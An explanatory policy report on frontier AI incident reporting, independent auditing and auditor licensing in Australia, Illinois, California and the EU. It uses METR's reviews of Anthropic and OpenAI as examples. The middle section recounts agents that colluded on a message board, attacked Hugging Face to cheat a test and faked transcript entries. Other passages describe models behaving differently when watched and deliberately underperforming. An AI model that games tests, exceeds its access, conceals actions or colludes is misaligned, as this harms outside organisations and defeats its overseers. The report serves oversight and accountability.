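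Australia is considering such a rule. On 10 November its government announced plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents promptly and to create a regulator to enforce this. A parliamentary committee then recommended extending limited-use protections, which already cover some cybersecurity reports. Under its proposal, regulators could not base penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). They could still penalise a company based on evidence from their own independent investigations. Neither the government's plans nor the committee's proposal is law yet.

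The main objection is that such a rule could shield negligence. Suppose a developer sees its agents probing outside systems in May, keeps testing, and reports a serious breach in July. Its report may be the best evidence that it ignored a warning. Under the Australian proposal, the regulator could not use the report to prove this and would have to rely on other sources, such as the company's original logs.

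How much a limited-use rule protects a company depends on whether the regulator is allowed to follow leads from the company's report. If so, the regulator loses some time but may still win its case. Otherwise, a careless company could put damaging facts beyond the regulator's reach by reporting them first. Legislators should let regulators use leads and any records that existed before the report. They should also deny protection to companies that report late, leave out important facts or fail to fix a danger they knew about. With those conditions, a limited-use rule seems worth having, because without it the regulator might never hear about the breach.

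### Would regulators drown in trivial reports?

Wider reporting duties would produce more reports, some of them worthless. If each of the 14,666 edits to the German wiki counted as an incident, the reports could overwhelm a regulator. Grouping events with a common cause, as the finance rules do, would put all the edits in one report and the 20 visa applications in another.

Regulators might then be able to manage the total. If ten frontier developers each reported 20 near misses a month, regulators would receive 2,400 reports a year. NHTSA expects about four times as many crash reports and still finds them useful for deciding what to investigate. But AI reports may take longer to understand, and regulators have little experience with them. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms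 from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The study by Gomez and colleagues doesn't show whether the volume would be manageable either, because it tested ten notable incidents, not the thousands of minor faults a developer sees in ordinary testing.

Regulators can also set different deadlines for different events. Companies would have to report a short list of events within days, including stolen weights and attacks by agents on other organisations. They could report near misses in a quarterly summary, which Arnold and Llerena would let them aggregate and anonymise. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to adjust the list, so that companies can stop reporting a kind of failure once it is well understood.

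Sorting incident reports will still take skilled people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the decisions California must make early in implementing SB 53. California also needs permission to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the federal government and some state agencies, but not with those developers. LawAI proposes letting the state send them confidential alerts.

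## How is an independent audit of an AI developer carried out?

In an independent audit, outsiders examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on the developer's own account of a failure, as they would with an incident report. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that there is no agreed standard for auditing a frontier AI company. Auditors have been working out their methods as they go and negotiating the terms with the companies they examine.

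### What an auditor can check

To find out whether a company follows its safety framework, an auditor needs records of decisions. Suppose the framework says that a named executive must approve the results of a biological-weapons test before a model goes on sale. The auditor would ask for the dated results, the approval and any exceptions, and would interview the people who ran the test. Checking compliance is harder when the framework's limits are vague. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

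To find out whether a model behaves as the company claims, the auditor needs the model itself, with the settings customers use. A version without safety filters is also useful, because it shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the filters. The auditor can then repeat the company's tests and add new ones.

Controls include filters, systems that monitor AI agents, and security measures that protect a model's weights. Auditors get the best evidence about these controls by trying to break them. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading the company's security policy would probably not have revealed them, because systems can have unnoticed vulnerabilities even when staff follow the policy perfectly.

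### From criteria to follow-up

An audit starts with criteria, which can come from the company's framework, a law or industry practice. The result depends heavily on who writes them, because an auditor limited to repeating the company's chosen tests can only confirm that the company passed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors be free to set their own measures.

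The two sides then agree on the scope, meaning the models, dates and parts of the company that the auditor will examine. The biggest decision is whether to include models that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues explain how a narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. The auditor may find that the main chatbot is well protected but never examine a research model with wider permissions. A company may also guard its public service but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the public filters.

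The access terms set out what the auditor may see and how to protect it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and researchers at the strictest levels refer to unreleased models only by code names. Who selects the evidence matters most at this step, because a company that chooses which logs to hand over can influence the findings without altering any logs.

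Auditors usually want documents early so they can decide what to test and whom to question. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers could draw on passages missing from the public version of an earlier Anthropic report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, such as why a planned test has no result. Staff may reveal less if their managers are listening. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

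The auditor then tests the model, and has to choose which instructions, filters and tools to test it with. A poor choice can make the results worthless, because the model may behave differently with others. The results also depend on how much effort the auditor puts in. A few days of simple questions may miss an ability that a skilled attacker could bring out in a month.

An auditor must decide who bears the burden of proof. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The original review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this, without claiming that the risk was high. An auditor who looked only for proof of danger might have passed the same report.

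When the auditor writes up the findings, the main issue is how much control the company has over what is published. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. It gave METR far more data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

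An auditor who has read a developer's full report can at least tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. In a March review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted Anthropic report and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria.

Finally, the company repairs the faults. The auditor should return to test the repairs, because otherwise the public again has only the company's word that they worked. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would then prompt another review.

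### What each kind of access can establish

| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model, as a customer sees it | That the model does something dangerous when asked | Whether a more skilled user could get more from it |
| The model with its written reasoning visible and its filters off | What the model can do without filters; sometimes, whether it suspects a test | Whether the written reasoning reflects everything that affects its answers |
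| The model's internals, including its weights | Possible signs that it is underperforming on purpose; whether the model on sale is the one tested | How to interpret much of what the auditor finds |
| Training and computing records | What the company trained the model on, and whether it ran training it did not disclose | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | What staff don't know or won't say |

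At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could do little more than query a model, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some have since gained more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR may challenge in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get a narrower task and need permission to publish.

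Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents can be as useless as giving them none. But he worries that auditors with a desk and friends at the company will find it hard to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

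Access to staff seems worth that risk, because an auditor without it depends on what the company happened to write down. Rotating the people on site would help reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with three weeks and a customer's access can't provide as much assurance as one with years and full access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. Each level adds to the access of the one below. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon after January 2026.

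| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning visible and filters on or off; some internal information | Can find obvious faults; largely trusts what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, staff interviews | Can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice; may miss deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
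| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Can find most concealment; may miss extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Can find deliberate deception by a well-funded company; strong enough to verify a treaty | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

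At AAL-1, an auditor might report that after three weeks it had found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, the auditor could say that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size.

The paper rates the best practice of the time as AAL-1. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One of its early examples of AAL-1 is METR's (2025) pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. METR saw unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed during the process.

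METR's November 2026 assessment came closer to AAL-2. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the assessment focused on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also cover safety practices across the company. Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks optimistic, because even Anthropic's highest tier of access excludes model architecture.

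Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows. Still, the levels would make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof that it is safe.

### How METR investigated the Hugging Face breach

METR's investigation of the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, illustrates these choices. The investigators had questions to answer but no standard for OpenAI to pass or fail, so it was not a compliance audit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail.

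The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice and spent six days there in total. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had requested.

| Question | Preliminary answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol |
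| What were their instructions? | To break into a target program through one specified weakness |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up a message board on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and attacked the next day |
| What was their reasoning? | They wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and knew the attack was outside their task |
| Did they hide their actions? | Some did; about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all on a small scale |
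| Did they work together? | Yes, on a board with more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to attack as instructed, which pushed agents to cheat |

OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

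METR then tested whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a company selects the evidence.

The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not search the company's systems directly. It could not question the research model behind most of the attack either, because OpenAI had shut the model down and encrypted it. METR had to accept OpenAI's word on some points, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing from the days before 6 July.

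The seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR's outline for a full investigation includes tracing misconduct to particular training runs and checking whether the planned fixes address the cause. That could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation therefore gives good evidence about what the agents did, but little about whether they would do it again.

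OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator that needs a company's goodwill to be invited back isn't fully independent.

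### When a related model reads the evidence

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 1 million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to read 1,300 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the team checked selected passages.

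Agents using the same model had taken part in the attack. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objected that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company". Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised using flawed tools to make up for far too little human time.

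METR's report supports much of this criticism. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to see events from the attackers' point of view. When one described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project, it did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the plan. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

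The investigators reply that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. That is true, but it is also a reason to allow more time and more people. The concern about using a related model also applies to some findings more than others. The team could check a quotation or a message count against the original data, but it was less able to detect whether the model had overlooked an important episode or described it too kindly.

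A second reading by another developer's model would help, but OpenAI might refuse to let a competitor process its models' private reasoning. Using a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own computers could avoid that problem.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 of an auditor's tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is:

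(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

With a failure rate of 0.3%, this comes to about 5%. The auditor therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles 10 million requests a day would fail on about 30,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko explains that the researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an auditor may get no warning that a model will behave worse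 with the public.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, often without letting outsiders assess the new version. Test questions can also end up in training data, so a later model might score well because it was trained on the answers.

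Even a reliable test needs a standard to measure against, and few exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in its overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. She wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards from it.

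Auditors can partly address these problems. Chiodo suggests observing models when they don't detect that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen, so auditors would still need artificial tests. Auditors with access to a model's internals can also look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. But Steinhardt says the field doesn't "really know how to solve" the problem of models that adapt to their audience.

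The auditors' better argument is that they can be useful without certifying a model as safe. Brundage and colleagues say that even a limited audit adds meaningful evidence to a company's self-assessment. METR's recent work supports this. METR found that Anthropic's public August report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, and its three-week attack on Anthropic's systems exposed real vulnerabilities. Neither finding depended on a model behaving as it normally would during a test. Regulators can give considerable weight to faults like these, but much less to an audit that finds none.

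## Which laws require independent audits or license the auditors?

OpenAI voluntarily allowed METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. No other US state requires this. California will control who may sell certain AI audits but doesn't require any AI developer to buy one. The EU uses outside checks for the largest general-purpose models and for a small group of high-risk systems.

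The table compares these designs as of 4 December 2026. It includes the stricter system that California's government proposed in November, which is not law.

| Question | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | California's 2026 laws | California's November proposals | EU Code of Practice | EU certification, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Large AI developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Makers of some biometric systems and some products containing AI |
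| How often? | Yearly | When a company wants one | Continuously, from training to use | Normally for each new model | Before sale, after major changes and at renewal |
| Against what criteria? | The Act, including the developer's own framework | State law, or the auditor's approved methods | State standards | The risks in the Code and the developer's own limits | The AI Act's high-risk requirements |
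| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Company | Undecided; possibly the state | Developer | Usually the developer, from approved bodies |
| What access does the auditor get? | Set by the Act | Negotiated | "Sufficient" access to models | Enough to test the model properly | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort |
| Who sees the report? | State authorities; the public, with redactions | Mainly the company | Regulators, without redactions | AI Office | Developer; authorities learn the outcome |
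| What follows a bad result? | The Attorney General may sue | The auditor lists repairs; the audit may count in a lawsuit | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency | The developer must weigh it before release | No certificate, so no sale |

Only EU certification automatically keeps a product off the market after a bad result, and it applies to products such as facial recognition software, not to frontier models.

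### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure and incident rules largely follow those of California and New York, but its audits go "a significant step further", according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act.

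Much of the audit would check whether the company keeps its own commitments. The Act requires a large developer to write a safety framework and carry it out. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover risk assessment, precautions, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models in internal use. An auditor would look for evidence that staff met each commitment in the framework.

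The audits give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. If a framework promises that security staff will test the protection of model weights every quarter, and the auditor finds records for only three quarters, the company has clearly broken its promise. If the framework had promised "regular" tests, three in a year might have passed. New York's rule that frameworks must describe each topic "in detail" discourages this vagueness, and it may help in Illinois too if developers use one document for both states.

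A yearly audit is also better suited to checking a developer's procedures than its models. A developer may release several models between audits, so the auditor will often be checking decisions about a model that customers have stopped using. The findings can still show whether managers follow the rules when a launch is near, but they will come too late to change the launch of that model.

In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor, who must be independent of it. The state doesn't license or register these auditors, so the job could go to a large accounting firm with little experience of AI or a small research group that has never audited anything. If a developer picks someone unqualified or too friendly, officials may find out only when they read the report.

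LegiScan lists access among the matters the Act regulates, so an Illinois auditor can cite a legal duty when asking a company for evidence, whereas METR had only an agreement with OpenAI. The auditor and the company may still disagree about what the auditor needs to see. For example, the company could hand over every policy document but resist a request for the raw logs.

Illinois's rules on audit reports are stricter than any METR has been able to negotiate. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. It must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

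The long retention period could be important after an accident, because an investigator in Illinois could compare the full report with the public one. Readers of METR's November assessment had no way to check whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing most of the strongest evidence. But if Illinois receives only the redacted copy, the Attorney General will have to know that something is missing before asking for the rest.

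The main legal effect of a critical report is to give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit, since a developer that ignored its framework has broken the Act. The report does not by itself stop the company from selling its model. Customers and insurers might react before the Attorney General does.

If developers have all of 2028 to complete the first audit, the public may not see a report until late 2028 or early 2029.

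### How California and New York dropped their audits

California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits from 2026. Legislators then added an audit requirement to SB 53 that would have started in 2030. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they removed it and raised the revenue threshold for large developers "to address opposition concerns."

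An early version of New York's RAISE Act would also have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul's later amendments, which brought the law closer to SB 53, did not restore it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither California's nor New York's final law requires annual independent audits.

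There was a reasonable argument for waiting to require audits. In 2025 very few organisations could have audited a frontier developer, and there were no agreed criteria. Compulsory audits might have produced expensive reports from firms that didn't understand what they were auditing.

But SB 53's audits would not have started for more than four years, which would have given auditors time to hire and train people. By dropping the requirement, California removed their best reason to prepare. Illinois's audit duty starts about 18 months after the governor signed the law, so its first auditors will have much less time.

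### Who may sell an audit in California

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 sets rules for people who carry out certain audits, and SB 813 creates an official status for especially qualified auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", but neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that they do.

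AB 1405 makes registration compulsory from 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A law-firm summary on Mondaq sets out the main rules:

- An auditor must tell the agency what services it offers, which California laws it audits against, what qualifications it holds and what procedures it follows.
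- It may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not review its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months.
- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Suppose an engineer runs a developer's biological-weapons tests until March 2029 and then joins an audit firm. The firm couldn't send her to examine those tests until March 2030, but it could send her to a competitor the next day. Mondaq's summary doesn't mention a waiting period for auditors who leave to work for a company they have just audited, though an auditor hoping for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues wanted waiting periods for moves between auditing and industry.

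Each report must include the audit's scope, results and limitations, state whether the company followed its own safety standards, and list repairs for any faults. The auditor must also sign and date a statement on compliance. The limitations section may be the most useful part for outside readers because, if they can get the report, the company could no longer present a narrow test as a full examination without contradicting its own auditor.

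The law treats certified public accountants in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy as having met some of the independence and reporting requirements, and the Board coordinates enforcement for them. This avoids duplication, since accountants already have strict rules on conflicts of interest. But those rules don't cover how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, so a developer could end up with an independent auditor who tests models poorly.

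The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal would be a serious punishment for a firm that depends on audits for its income, but less so for a consultancy that sells many other services.

AB 1405 covers only audits that assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a check of whether a developer follows the framework SB 53 requires, but probably not METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, because it did not test compliance with any law. Auditors must list the California laws they audit against, so "state law" seems to mean California law, and an audit done in San Francisco to satisfy Illinois law might not be covered either.

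### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for assessing them. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. Auditors don't have to apply, and developers don't have to hire an IVO.

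The early drafts offered developers a much larger reward. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

That presumption could have protected careless companies, because private certifiers would have competed for customers and a developer would have had good reason to choose the least demanding one that still came with legal protection. Legislators removed the presumption. They also dropped a later plan for a state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written separate standards for basic compliance and for best practice.

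Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Mondaq's summary calls the exact meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A jury could hear that the developer paid for a serious audit and fixed what the auditor found, but it could also hear that the company did nothing after the auditor warned about the fault that later injured the plaintiff.

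The second possibility may deter some developers. An audit report is a dated list of weaknesses that a plaintiff's lawyer can request, and a company can avoid creating one by never commissioning an audit. SB 813 therefore rewards developers that are confident in their precautions and intend to act on what an audit finds, which are the companies the public has least reason to worry about. Because the scheme is voluntary, it can't do much about the others.

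To keep costs down, the law requires the agency to let companies reuse earlier audits done for substantially similar requirements, such as those of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Someone would have to compare the two sets of requirements and fill any gaps. That comparison could be lengthy for a frontier developer, because ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general, so a company could meet it without testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

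Independent verification organizations (IVOs) must report to the agency and the Legislature every year on their methods, governance and any funding sources that bear on their independence. The first reports are due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The reports will at least let legislators see whether an IVO gets most of its income from one developer.

### The deadlines after Newsom's order

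Newsom moved up the dates in both laws nine days after signing them. Published summaries disagree about the new dates, so the best source is the order itself, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application process for IVOs, instead of the 1 January 2028 deadline in SB 813.

The order gives the agency a separate deadline of 1 December 2027 to complete its preparations under AB 1405 and begin the work of the auditor register. Mondaq's summary gives this date in one place and 1 May in another. The order applies the May date only to the section of state law on IVOs, so December is correct for the register.

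Newsom can tell a state agency to work faster, but he can't change the date a statute takes effect for private firms, so registration remains optional until 1 January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. Illinois developers could still choose a registered auditor before then, which would be a sensible way to show they take independence seriously.

Both new dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, and the agency would then have to meet only the deadlines in the two laws.

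### The plan for compulsory verification

The order also asked for advice on making audits compulsory. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California, the report recommends that the state write baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

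In Illinois, a developer that makes modest promises can pass an audit by keeping them. Under the California plan, it would also have to meet a minimum set by the state. California would have to write standards specific enough to test, even though experts still disagree about how to measure several of the main risks.

Licensed IVOs would handle part of that problem. They would turn the standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. For example, if the state required that a model not give meaningful help with a biological weapon, the IVO would decide which questions to ask, which filters to keep on and how good an answer must be to count as help.

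These choices could easily decide whether a model passes. If developers hired their own IVOs, they might look for ones with easy tests. The report therefore proposes letting the state revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or skill. It also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers choose, CalMatters reports. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

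Having the state assign auditors looks like the better protection, because it removes, before the audit begins, the auditor's reason to please the company. The threat of revoking a licence works only after someone notices a bad audit. That threat may also not be credible at first, because if California has only two or three qualified IVOs, removing one would leave the others with more work than they could do.

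The order had also asked whether IVOs should work on site at large developers. On-site staff could learn of a risky training run before it starts, which a yearly audit can't do. Anthropic already gives METR staff this kind of access by agreement. A legal requirement would extend it to companies that have shown less interest, and would stop companies from ending it when the findings became embarrassing.

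The report proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could work against the report's other proposals, because companies would pay more tax for being examined more thoroughly. With a 10% surcharge, for example, a company would pay $100,000 in tax on a $1 million audit and $500,000 on a $5 million audit. A charge based on revenue or computing power would raise the same money without this effect.

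The plan would also give the state emergency shutdown powers, and every part of it needs legislation. If legislators made verification compulsory from January 2028 and the agency did not publish the IVO criteria until its deadline of 1 May 2027, auditors would have eight months to prepare.

### The EU: outside tests for the largest models

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but lets the developers do the testing themselves. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models too.

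A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases: if the model is at least as safe as a similar one whose risks have already been assessed, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible, since a small update shouldn't need a full new examination and a shortage of evaluators shouldn't stop all releases. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and it usually has a launch date in mind. The AI Office should ask for evidence whenever a signatory relies on either exception, especially if the same company can never find an evaluator.

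These evaluations are narrower than the Illinois audits. An evaluator might find that a model can write dangerous computer viruses, but would not normally check whether managers followed the framework when they approved the model. An Illinois auditor could confirm that managers followed the framework without testing the model. A developer operating in both places may need two kinds of expert.

A bad result under the Code has no automatic effect, but the developer must consider it before release. The AI Office can also ask questions or start using its legal powers. The EU chose a lighter approach for frontier models than for the largest online platforms, which must have yearly independent audits under a separate law.

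### Notified bodies, and why most high-risk systems won't need one

For some high-risk systems, the AI Act uses the EU's older method for checking dangerous products, which is examination by a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law. If it refuses a certificate, the developer can't legally sell the system.

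Under Article 43, this outside check is the exception. The Act lists eight areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement. In seven of them, developers always assess their own systems. The maker of a program that rejects job applicants checks its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration that the program complies, and can then start selling it. New York City, by contrast, requires employers who use such a tool to have a yearly outside bias audit.

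The eighth area is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or try to read their emotions from physical features. Even here, a developer can assess its own system if it fully applies the official European standards for the Act's requirements. If those standards don't exist or the developer doesn't fully follow them, a notified body must do the assessment. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does it instead of a notified body.

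The standards are late, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, outside checks will be compulsory for all high-risk biometric systems. The checks will become optional for many of those systems once the standards appear, which would give developers a reason to want the standards finished.

AI in products such as medical devices is assessed under the law for those products. Under EU medical law, many diagnostic programs already need assessment by a notified body, which will also check the AI requirements. So although self-assessment will be enough in nearly all the stand-alone areas, it won't be enough for much of the AI that doctors use.

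Some developers can avoid the high-risk rules. If a system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by date, its developer can conclude that it isn't high-risk and record the reasons. Regulators can challenge the conclusion, but no outsider has to approve it in advance.

When a notified body is involved, it examines the developer's quality system and technical documents, and can get full access to training and test data if it needs them. It may examine the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Four years would be far too long for a frontier model, but it is more reasonable for a face-matching program that does the same job throughout.

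The EU has therefore put its strongest checks in areas where it had experience. Engineers can measure how often a system confuses two faces, and a notified body can compare the result with a stated limit. Nobody can yet measure the risk that an AI agent will escape its developer's control and check it against a limit in the same way.

### Promises and bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

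The milestones for these commitments will mean little without agreed criteria. One company could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its committee had met, another could let specialists test its unreleased models, and both could say they had kept their promise. The Accord might still help by getting more companies used to outside auditors before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

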